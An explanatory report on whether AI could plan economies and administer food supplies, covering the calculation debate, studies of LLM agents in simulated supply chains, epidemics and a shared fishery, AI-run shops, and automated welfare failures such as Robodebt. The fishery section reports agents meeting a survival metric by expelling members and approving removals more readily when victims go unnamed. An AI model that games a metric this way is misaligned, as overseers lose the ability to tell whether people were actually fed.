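An AI system might have handled the warnings better. It could have compared prices in every market with the official forecast each week, and it would have had no pride in the forecast. But if the ministry had restricted it to official statistics, it would have ignored Save the Children, as the donors did. It could also have explained away the prices, as officials did when they blamed a taste for maize. A ministry could make this harder by requiring the system to state in advance what evidence would change its conclusion.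 If Suhrawardy had said before the June search how little rice would count as proof of a shortage, he would have found it harder to keep blaming hoarders afterwards.

An AI administrator's warnings could still cause the panic Suhrawardy feared. When a system can set quotas and prices, traders will watch its forecasts closely, and an honest warning could start the buying that makes food unaffordable. Keeping the warning secret would delay relief and leave the public unable to press for it.

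An AI system would not need to share Stalin's hostility to Ukrainians to act on it. A system that learned to set quotas from the 1928 targets would treat leaving Ukrainians with less grain as normal, even if it were instructed to treat everyone alike. But a government that orders an AI system to starve a region is misusing it, so the Soviet death toll is poor evidence of how many people incompetence alone could kill.

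Malawi is the closest match, and by far the smallest of the three famines. At most about 1 in 4,000 Malawians died, compared with at least 1 in 40 people in Bengal. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the difference would fit a pattern in which honest mistakes usually end sooner because the people in charge want to correct them once they see the hunger. Correcting an AI administrator's mistakes would still depend on people, because newspapers and voters can pressure a minister but not software. Their pressure would help only if the minister could still overrule the system.

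## Whether an AI could know enough to plan an economy

China's planners set grain quotas from harvest figures that were at least two years old. An AI administrator could use satellite images, warehouse records and daily sales to revise every quota overnight. This prospect has revived a century-old dispute over whether a central authority can run an economy. The authority has to obtain data on what people need and how to produce it, then compute a plan. Computing the plan is now fairly easy, but economists still disagree about whether anyone could obtain the data.

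### Computing a plan

Most goods take other goods to make, so a plan has to cover more than what people consume. The economist Wassily Leontief put this in an equation:

x = Ax + d

Here d is final demand, the amount of each good that households want. A is a table of how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good. The total output of each good is x, and Ax is the part that production uses up.

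Suppose an economy makes only grain and fuel, and distilleries make the fuel from grain. A tonne of grain takes 0.1 tonnes of grain for seed and 0.1 tonnes of fuel for tractors. A tonne of fuel takes 2 tonnes of grain. Households need 600 tonnes of grain and 50 tonnes of fuel. If g is the total output of grain and f the total output of fuel:

g = 0.1g + 2f + 600

f = 0.1g + 50

The solution is 1,000 tonnes of grain and 150 tonnes of fuel. Of the grain, 100 tonnes are used as seed, 300 go to the distilleries and 600 go to households.

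Now suppose that the tractors really burn 0.12 tonnes of fuel per tonne of grain instead of 0.10. Growing 1,000 tonnes then takes 120 tonnes of fuel, which leaves households with 30 tonnes instead of 50. If the ministry protects household fuel, the farms get only 100 tonnes and harvest 833 tonnes of grain. After grain is set aside for seed and the distilleries, households get 450 tonnes, a quarter less than they need.

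Errors in the planner's estimate of what households need (d) also spread through the economy. If households need 60 tonnes more grain than the planner thought, the harvest has to be 86 tonnes larger, because growing the extra grain takes seed and fuel, and producing the extra fuel takes grain. The more of its output an economy uses up in production, the more it magnifies such errors.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a program that solved the equation for 2,600 goods in about eight milliseconds. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko once joked that a fully balanced and detailed plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years, even with computers. He was thinking of millions of products and the conflicting demands of officials, which a single equation leaves out. The joke appears in the 1990 foreword to *Economic Calculation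 in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920), the essay that began the dispute.

### The socialist calculation debate

Leontief's equation assumes one way of making each good. A planner can use it to work out how much fuel the tractors need, but not whether horses would be better than tractors. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not make such choices rationally. If the state owns all the land, machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and the planner cannot compare the costs of two methods that would both work. People could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, but those trades would not set a price for tractors.

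The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would set a price for every input and tell state managers to use the cheapest methods at those prices. It would raise an input's price when stocks ran low and lower the price when they piled up. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the American economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that Lange seemed to have won decisively. By 1990 Heilbroner had concluded that Mises was right.

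Trial and error is a risky way to feed people, because a wrong price can do harm before the board corrects it. A board that reacts to old stock figures can also overcorrect, as often happens in simulated supply chains. Someone would also have to check that managers reported their costs honestly, and Mises's ally Friedrich Hayek thought this would take an enormous bureaucracy.

Lange later wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that this made the market look old-fashioned. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had also shown how to calculate accounting prices without a market. His method answers Mises's objection only if the planner already knows the available production methods, the stocks of resources and what people want.

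In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no single mind could ever have all the information needed to plan an economy. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. Statistics omit these details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ledger might list 30 tonnes of maize the same way whether it is dry and beside a railway or damp and behind a washed-out bridge.

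Hayek thought prices let people use knowledge they do not have. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. But prices reflect people's needs only when they can pay, and many families in Malawi's famine could not afford food.

Some knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so better data about what they already wanted would not have revealed the demand.

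### The case that AI favours central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can use, and by letting the head office process far more of that data.

The model has a head office and two managers, who could each run a café. A manager puts effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort fully, so how hard she works depends on what she expects to gain. After a quarrel with the head office, she can still profit from what she has learned only if she owns the café.

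Two quantities then determine who should own the cafés:

- The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when the head office directs both cafés together.
- *Local autonomy*, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could obtain without the head office. It runs from 0 to 1.

The model divides the profits by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the business. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then λ/6 if the head office owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when:

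λ > 1 + 3α

The head office's incentive is always stronger when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, the head office should own both cafés whenever joint direction makes her effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. Central ownership can also be better below that threshold.

All this assumes that the head office can use what the managers know. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, the head office gains no coordination benefit from owning the cafés, and the managers should own them. This is Hayek's conclusion, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to overturn it by making the knowledge transferable.

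The head office also has to be able to process what it learns. For N similar cafés, of which it can process K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if the head office can process 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can process all 100.

Some companies worked this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite evidence that American firms that invest more in information technology grow larger and more concentrated. This evidence fits their argument, but those firms bought their supplies and equipment at market prices and could go bankrupt if they planned badly.

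Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that several forces still favour local decisions. People are better at reading some signals on the spot, such as a customer's expression. AI systems can fail in rare situations with little data, which for a food system would include the worst droughts. A local decision-maker can also react faster than a distant one, especially in turbulent times, and laws may require a person to decide. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

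In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local businesses. Staff at a franchise's headquarters often know more about marketing and supply than its local managers do, so AI could give a café owner those skills and make her independent. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a firm. The model leaves out dishonesty, since it assumes that a manager's knowledge reaches the head office intact, whereas a farmer who expects the state to take his grain has a reason to hide it.

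### Replies from Hayek's side

A firm can plan its own work because markets exist outside it. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that this remains true however good the firm's AI is. A café chain can compare gas ovens with electric ones because it can look up what both cost. If a single planner replaced every market, it would have no outside prices to consult.

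An AI planner could try to estimate the missing prices from old data. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* objects that models learn from data that markets produced, including what people gave up to get one thing instead of another. A planner that abolished markets would cut off the supply of new data. Its estimates might be good in the first year but worse by the tenth, as new products and methods appeared.

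Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* goes further and argues that central planning is impossible in principle. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who set themselves new goals, and Martinelli holds that neither AI nor a government agency can replace them. That claim is risky because AI is changing so fast. A model in the mathematics study by Khaitan and colleagues already chose which open problems to attempt, although people had told it to choose some. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues more modestly that people still have to specify which outcomes matter.

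According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that central planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not because planners lack intelligence.

Self-driving cars are a good counterexample to the idea that machines cannot acquire tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is much simpler than judging people, as a bank manager does when he senses that a borrower is in trouble. It adds that a model learns only from what someone chose to record. This dependence on records is a real difficulty but not a fixed limit, because cameras and sensors keep expanding what people can record.

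Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens some kinds of planning, such as logistics within firms and governments. He objects to planning a whole economy partly because people have incentives to hide the truth and to manipulate whatever the planner measures, and they would have these incentives however intelligent the AI was.

How much the replies matter depends on the job. Martinelli sets a demanding standard, requiring a planner to give each of 1,000 people the exact car they would have chosen in a free market. A grain administrator has to get enough calories to everyone until the next harvest. That takes much less discovery than inventing the Walkman or satisfying every taste, though the administrator still needs to know about the damp maize and the washed-out bridge.

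### A simulated planner that beat simulated markets

Fernández Salguero's 2026 study compares planning with markets in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3%, solves Leontief's equation and sets aside reserves of essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output over ten rounds as shortages push prices up and surpluses push them down. A "meta-market" has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The study scores each system on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

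| Average loss | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 held-out economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 100 further economies | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The planner performed best in every economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market and 67% for the meta-market.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless says that the result does not show planning to be superior, because the program favours the planner:

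- The planner used the production matrix A, but the market firms did not. They neither bought inputs from one another nor responded to shortages further up the supply chain.
- In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them. The planner set a target for every sector.
- The planner raised the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed. The market had no rationing or emergency buying.
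- The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.
- The scoring treated the planner's total output as if all of it could reach households. In the grain and fuel economy, this would count 1,000 tonnes of grain as food when only 600 tonnes were left to eat.

Running 100 more economies could not correct these faults, because the same program generated every economy. The planner also received the true matrix, the true capacity of every sector and a summary of hidden local information. It therefore had most of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not obtain.

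### What faster data would fix

Faster data would remove much of the delay. In the earlier example of two grain regions and a city, accurate figures at harvest time would have let the planner lower region A's quota so that everyone had enough. But leaders also have to be willing to act on bad news, and Mao was not.

Faster reporting would not correct false reports. Malawi's inflated cassava estimate would have been just as misleading if officials had updated it every day. Satellite images can expose some exaggerated harvest figures, but they cannot show how much grain is in a barn. Fernández Salguero's program includes a test in which people overstate their needs by 15% to 140%. An audit detects 91% of the lies, and the penalties make lying unprofitable. But the test gives the auditor a signal that is close to the truth and that nobody can corrupt, and a ministry that relies on its own local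 officials would not have one.

Faster data could even encourage lying, which China's fixed quotas were partly meant to prevent. If an AI administrator instead raised a village's quota by 800 kg for every extra tonne of grain the administrator detected, the village would keep 200 kg of each extra tonne it reported and all of any it hid.

Speed also would not help if the planner had left out a variable. Daily counts of dead sparrows would have made China's campaign against them look like a success, because the planners were not counting the insects the birds ate.

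People also change their behaviour in response to a plan, so a system that learned from their past behaviour can mispredict what they will do next. Farmers who keep only 200 kg of each extra tonne may plant less the following year. Satellite images could reveal the smaller fields within weeks, in time for the ministry to buy grain abroad. But the ministry could not learn from the images how far to cut the quota to get farmers to plant more again.

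## How AI agents manage simulated supply chains, epidemics and shared resources

A correction in the right direction can still do harm because it takes time to work. Suppose a town's grain store is 100 tonnes below its target, and every week the manager orders 80% of the shortage she counts. If the grain arrives before the next count, the shortage falls to 20 tonnes, then to 4, and soon disappears. If each delivery takes two weeks longer, she counts the same 100 tonnes missing in the second and third weeks and orders another 80 tonnes each time. By the seventh week the store has 156 tonnes more than its target.

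Let e(t) be the shortage in week t, with a surplus counted as negative. If k is the fraction she corrects and d is the delay in weeks:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t − d)

The error dies out only if:

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The table shows what happens at k = 0.8 if she also sends surplus grain away by the same rule.

| Delay (d) | Upper limit on k | Result of correcting 80% of the error |
|---|---|---|
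| 0 | 2 | Shortage of 20 tonnes, then 4, then 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | Surplus of 76 tonnes, shortage of 55, surplus of 38, and so on down |
| 2 | 0.62 | Surplus of 156 tonnes, shortage of 215, surplus of 320, and so on up |

At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Putting e(t) = zᵗ into the equation gives zᵈ(z − 1) = −k, and the swings keep their size when z is a complex number of length 1 at some angle θ. The two sides then have the same length if 2 sin(θ/2) = k, and the smallest positive angle at which they also have the same direction is θ = π/(2d + 1). So k = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is the same limit written with a sine.

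With a ten-week delay, the manager could safely correct only about 15% of the shortage each week, so the town would stay short for a long time. She would do better to subtract the grain she has already ordered before ordering more. In the second week she would then order 80% of the remaining 20 tonnes, and the store would reach its target without overshooting. Stock that a manager has ordered but not yet received is called the *supply line*, and people often forget to count it.

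### The beer game

The *beer game*, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, simulates a supply chain with these delays. Every week a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to make. They pay for the stock they hold and pay more for orders they cannot fill. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

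In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. The retailer runs short and orders extra. The wholesaler mistakes the extra for further growth in demand and orders even more, and the same happens at each stage up to the factory. This is the *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in demand become large swings in orders upstream. Researchers measure it with the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

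The management researcher John Sterman showed in 1989 that players cause these swings by undercounting goods they have ordered but not yet received. On average, they counted about a third of those goods, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). When Joo and colleagues simulated a supply chain whose members ordered the way Sterman's players did, the bullwhip ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory.

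In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Costs were roughly double the students' with older models such as GPT-4o mini, but 33% lower with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

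The averages hid large differences between runs. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

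The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the factory's varied greatly, and the differences grew over the weeks. The differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

Long and colleagues first tried to steady the agents by asking for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. This did not help because the model kept making the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog. A cap on spending worked better, cutting Qwen's variation from 26% to 12% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. Training also worked, but only when a single model learned from the results of all four companies. When each company had its own model, trained only on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A government could have the same problem if every ministry trained an agent to meet its own budget.

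Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with that week's sales alone.

These models were all small or cheap, and far weaker than the best of late 2026. Beating students also takes little skill. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, a simple *order-up-to rule* cost less than half as much as ordering the way people do. Each day, the rule adds the stock on hand to the supply line, subtracts unfilled orders, and orders enough to return the total to a fixed target.

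### A typhoon warning

Joo and colleagues' own experiment, from November 2026, used much newer models. In their chain, an importer receives goods from an overseas factory through a port that a typhoon may close for three days. The first warning, on day 11, gives a 50% chance of closure. Deliveries take four days, so after that warning only orders placed on days 11 and 12 can arrive before the possible closure on day 17. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.

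The importer would lose about 12 units in a closure, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure means an expected loss of 6 units. As a benchmark, the researchers used an order-up-to rule that adds this expected loss to the importer's target. They ran the AI agents on ten patterns of customer demand, with and without warnings.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders when the update pointed to closure (rule = 1) | Average change in cost from having the warnings |
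|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 1 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | +169 |

The warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand patterns. The smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. On average, no model benefited from the warnings, even when the port did close.

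Opus, Terra and Sol lost money mainly by holding stock they did not need, whereas Sonnet made the shortage worse. Its wholesaler stocked up as a precaution and used up the stock of the importer, the one company that needed a reserve. When the warning pointed to closure and the port did close, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been without a warning. Sonnet's agents kept ordering heavily while the port was shut. They counted at most 27% of their supply line, less than Sterman's players did, while the other three models counted between 47% and 90%.

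Opus 5.5 was close to the best models of late 2026, but all four models ran with little time to reason, and more time might have helped. The simulation's costs also differ from those of a food supply. An unfilled order costs only twice as much per day as a unit in storage, so the cheapest policy lets a company run short about a third of the time. No food ministry could accept that, and some of the extra stock that Joo and colleagues count as overreaction would be prudent for grain. They found that a small reserve was still best when they doubled the cost of a shortage, but even the doubled cost falls far below the harm of hunger.

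### A fire at the supplier

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), another study from November 2026, tested an unannounced disruption. Four agents ran a supply chain for 12 rounds, and in half the games a fire in round 5 destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three rounds. The study used three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

The AI agents' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand at the retailer, and 13 to 179 times as much at the supplier. They often ordered nothing for several rounds and then a large batch, although small orders carried no extra charge. Under a rule that passed on each order it received, orders varied about as much as demand, except at the supplier during the fire. An order-up-to rule did much worse because it kept revising its demand forecast to follow recent figures. Under that rule, the supplier's orders varied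 41 times as much as demand without a fire and 120 times as much with one.

These swings mostly affected the upstream stages of the supply chain. The AI-run chains still filled at least 94% of customers' orders in every game, with or without a fire, although they usually had lower total scores than the simple rules.

Amar then repeated some games with the same model and the same customer demand. In one, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. One set of games suggested that the fire made GPT-6 Luna's factory orders swing about six times as much, while the other suggested that it had hardly any effect. A ministry that tested its grain system in only one simulated drought could likewise get a reassuring result by luck.

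The study also shows that a technical fault can be mistaken for a decision. In the first set of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order for zero units. A food administrator needs to distinguish a district that needs no grain from one for which the software crashed.

### An AI mayor in an epidemic

Delay does more harm in an epidemic than in a supply chain, because infections spread while the manager waits. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (January 2026) made GPT-5 nano the mayor of a simulated city of one million people. Each week the model received the number of new cases and set the level of business closures, from 0% to 100%.

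In the simplest version, each infected person at first infects two others, and a full shutdown cuts transmission by 80%. Early in the outbreak, cases therefore fall only if the mayor sets the shutdown level above 62.5%. Without restrictions, cases grow by about half each week, so they more than double if the mayor waits two weeks for clearer evidence.

The mayor tended to react after cases had risen. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added a paragraph to its instructions explaining that infections cause more infections and that restrictions slow them. The mayor then acted earlier, and total cases over the year fell by about a third. The improvement was similar in a second version of the city, where people became more cautious on their own as cases rose.

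They also averaged the decisions of ten copies of the mayor. This raised total cases by about a third in the simplest version without the explanation, but halved them with it. They suggest that one copy's bad decision could distort the average, or that averaging strengthened the mayor's tendency to stick with its previous policy. The second seems more likely, because if nine copies choose a 70% shutdown and one chooses none, the average is still 63%. As with the repeated orders in the beer game, asking the same model more often did not correct an error that its copies shared.

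GPT-5 nano was a very small model even in 2025. Its instructions told it to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions, so it may have been slow partly because it was following them. The study did not compare the AI with human mayors or with a simple rule, such as closing businesses above a fixed number of cases, so its results cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than either. The AI mayor received perfect case counts every week and faced no courts, protests or elections, whereas a real mayor would have to act on late and incomplete reports.

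### A fishery with its own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five AI agents a lake to share for 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. The remaining fish doubled after each round, up to the lake's capacity. In some games the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A community counted as surviving if no agent starved during the 12 rounds.

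| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Nearly half the communities without laws failed even with the plentiful lake. A fixed rule of seven fish each would have worked every time, because catching 35 of 100 fish leaves 65, more than enough to refill the lake. Communities with laws did better, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

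The same rule fails when the smallest lake can hold only 56 fish. If five agents keep catching seven fish each, 42 remain for the next round, then 14, then none. Four agents could keep catching seven each indefinitely. To last all 12 rounds, a community of five has to build up savings while fish are plentiful, remove a member or let someone starve. Agents often proposed removing members but almost always voted against it.

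In one variant for this lake, a single agent could pass laws without a vote. Six of 40 communities survived, compared with one of 40 under majority voting, but the difference could be due to chance. The ruler also passed slightly fewer laws per game than the voters did, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sole power from that of making fewer laws. At most, it suggests that removing the need for agreement was not enough to save most communities.

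Two other changes each raised survival to 27.5%, or 11 communities in 40: giving the agents more time to reason, and giving the community a reserve of 100 units to share out. With more reasoning, all 11 survived by removing members, who do not count as having starved. With a reserve, ten of the 11 kept all five members. A government that looked only at the survival rate could not tell whether an administrator had fed everyone or removed some of them.

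The form of a law also affected how agents voted. They approved the same removal law 8% of the time when a preview named the member it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. A human official who approves a table of grain quotas faces a similar choice, since the table does not name the families who will not get enough food.

The eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, were well behind the best models of late 2026, and no humans played. The lake follows one simple formula, and nobody can send food from outside.

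### Real businesses

No simulation fully captures the suppliers, staff and customers of a real shop. The best-known early test was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder. With newer models and better tools, Anthropic largely eliminated loss-making weeks and opened shops in New York and London. People could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors.

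Andon Labs, which also worked on that project, has since put AI agents in charge of larger businesses. A lead agent directs others that handle buying, customers and deliveries, and people do only the physical work (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 the company gave an agent called Luna a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*), but had already made large unnecessary orders. The shop was still losing money in September (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

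At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026). In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's takings.

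The latest test used some of the strongest models available. On 30 November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that one business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

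GPT-6.2 Astra came first in this test, partly because it spent little on advertising. It made no sales and lost an average of $89. A grain administrator could not limit its losses by spending little, because people would go hungry if it ordered nothing. Three days is also too short to judge a new business, and neither this test nor the shops had a human manager running the same business for comparison.

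## Automated errors in benefits, debts and food rations

The AI agents that ran shops and managed simulated lakes could do little harm to the public. Welfare offices have let automated systems make decisions about people's money and food for more than a decade, and four of these systems made errors on a scale large enough for courts, auditors or economists to measure. They either demanded money that people did not owe or made *exclusion errors*, refusing a benefit or service to someone entitled to it.

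| | What the system did | False assumption | What people had to prove | People affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Compared tax records with the income people had reported | People earn the same amount every fortnight | Their earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | About 433,000 | 2015–2019 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Searched unemployment claims for fraud | A mismatch in the records means that someone lied | That they had not lied | At least 20,000 | 2013–2015 |
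| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Chose which claims to investigate | A missing payment or document is a sign of fraud | Every payment to the childcare provider | More than 40,000 parents | About 2005–2019 |
| Food rations, Jharkhand | Checked fingerprints and identity numbers | Anyone who fails the check is not a real recipient | Their identity, every month | 1.5 to 2 million | From 2016 |

### Robodebt's averaging error

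Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the payment falls as a person earns more in that fortnight. The tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits office. It treated a difference as a possible overpayment, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

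Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she draws a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She reports everything correctly and receives 13 payments of A$600. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. On that income she would have been due only:

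600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Averaging does no harm if income is steady or varies only a little. Someone who earns A$1,200 one fortnight and A$800 the next is due A$50 and then A$250. If her income is averaged to A$1,000, she is due A$150 each fortnight, which is the same total. The method fails when income moves between nothing and more than the benefit allows, as it often does for casual workers. It also works badly for students because the tax year and the academic year differ, as the Royal Commission's expert Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

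The government could have seen this from its own figures. Carney's *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) cites departmental data showing that fewer than one in ten clients had stable fortnightly incomes. In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff worked out by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

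Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the difference between the two sets of records, and the scheme treated anyone who did not as owing the debt. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. They might have moved house, misunderstood the letter or thrown away their old payslips.

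By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. It took money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people went hungry, and the court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. Carney gives a higher number of people affected, with 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

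### Why the warnings failed

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from its proposal. According to the paper that went to cabinet in March 2015, the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission later found that a senior official had deliberately misled ministers.

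The government also expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Commission found that he knew averaging might need a change in the law but failed to ask why that warning had disappeared.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that the department's permanent head told officials to stop work on the advice because she feared that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Officials from both departments misled the Ombudsman, and the government then used his report to defend Robodebt. The government added a manual step before the system applied averaging, but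 this did little to fix the underlying problem because averaging produced the same errors whether a person or a computer did it.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

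The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so the rulings did not stop the scheme. An appeal by the department would have taken a case to a second level, where outcomes were public, but the department did not appeal against Carney's rulings or similar later ones. It accepted the loss in each case and went on averaging everyone else's income, so the hundreds of appeals to the tribunal did not help people who had not appealed.

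A 2018 article by Carney helped prompt Social Services to consult an outside law firm, which said in a draft that August that averaging was not permitted. The department never asked for a final version and, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, did not promptly tell Human Services. Human Services did not brief the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, until August 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, five years after its lawyers' first warning.

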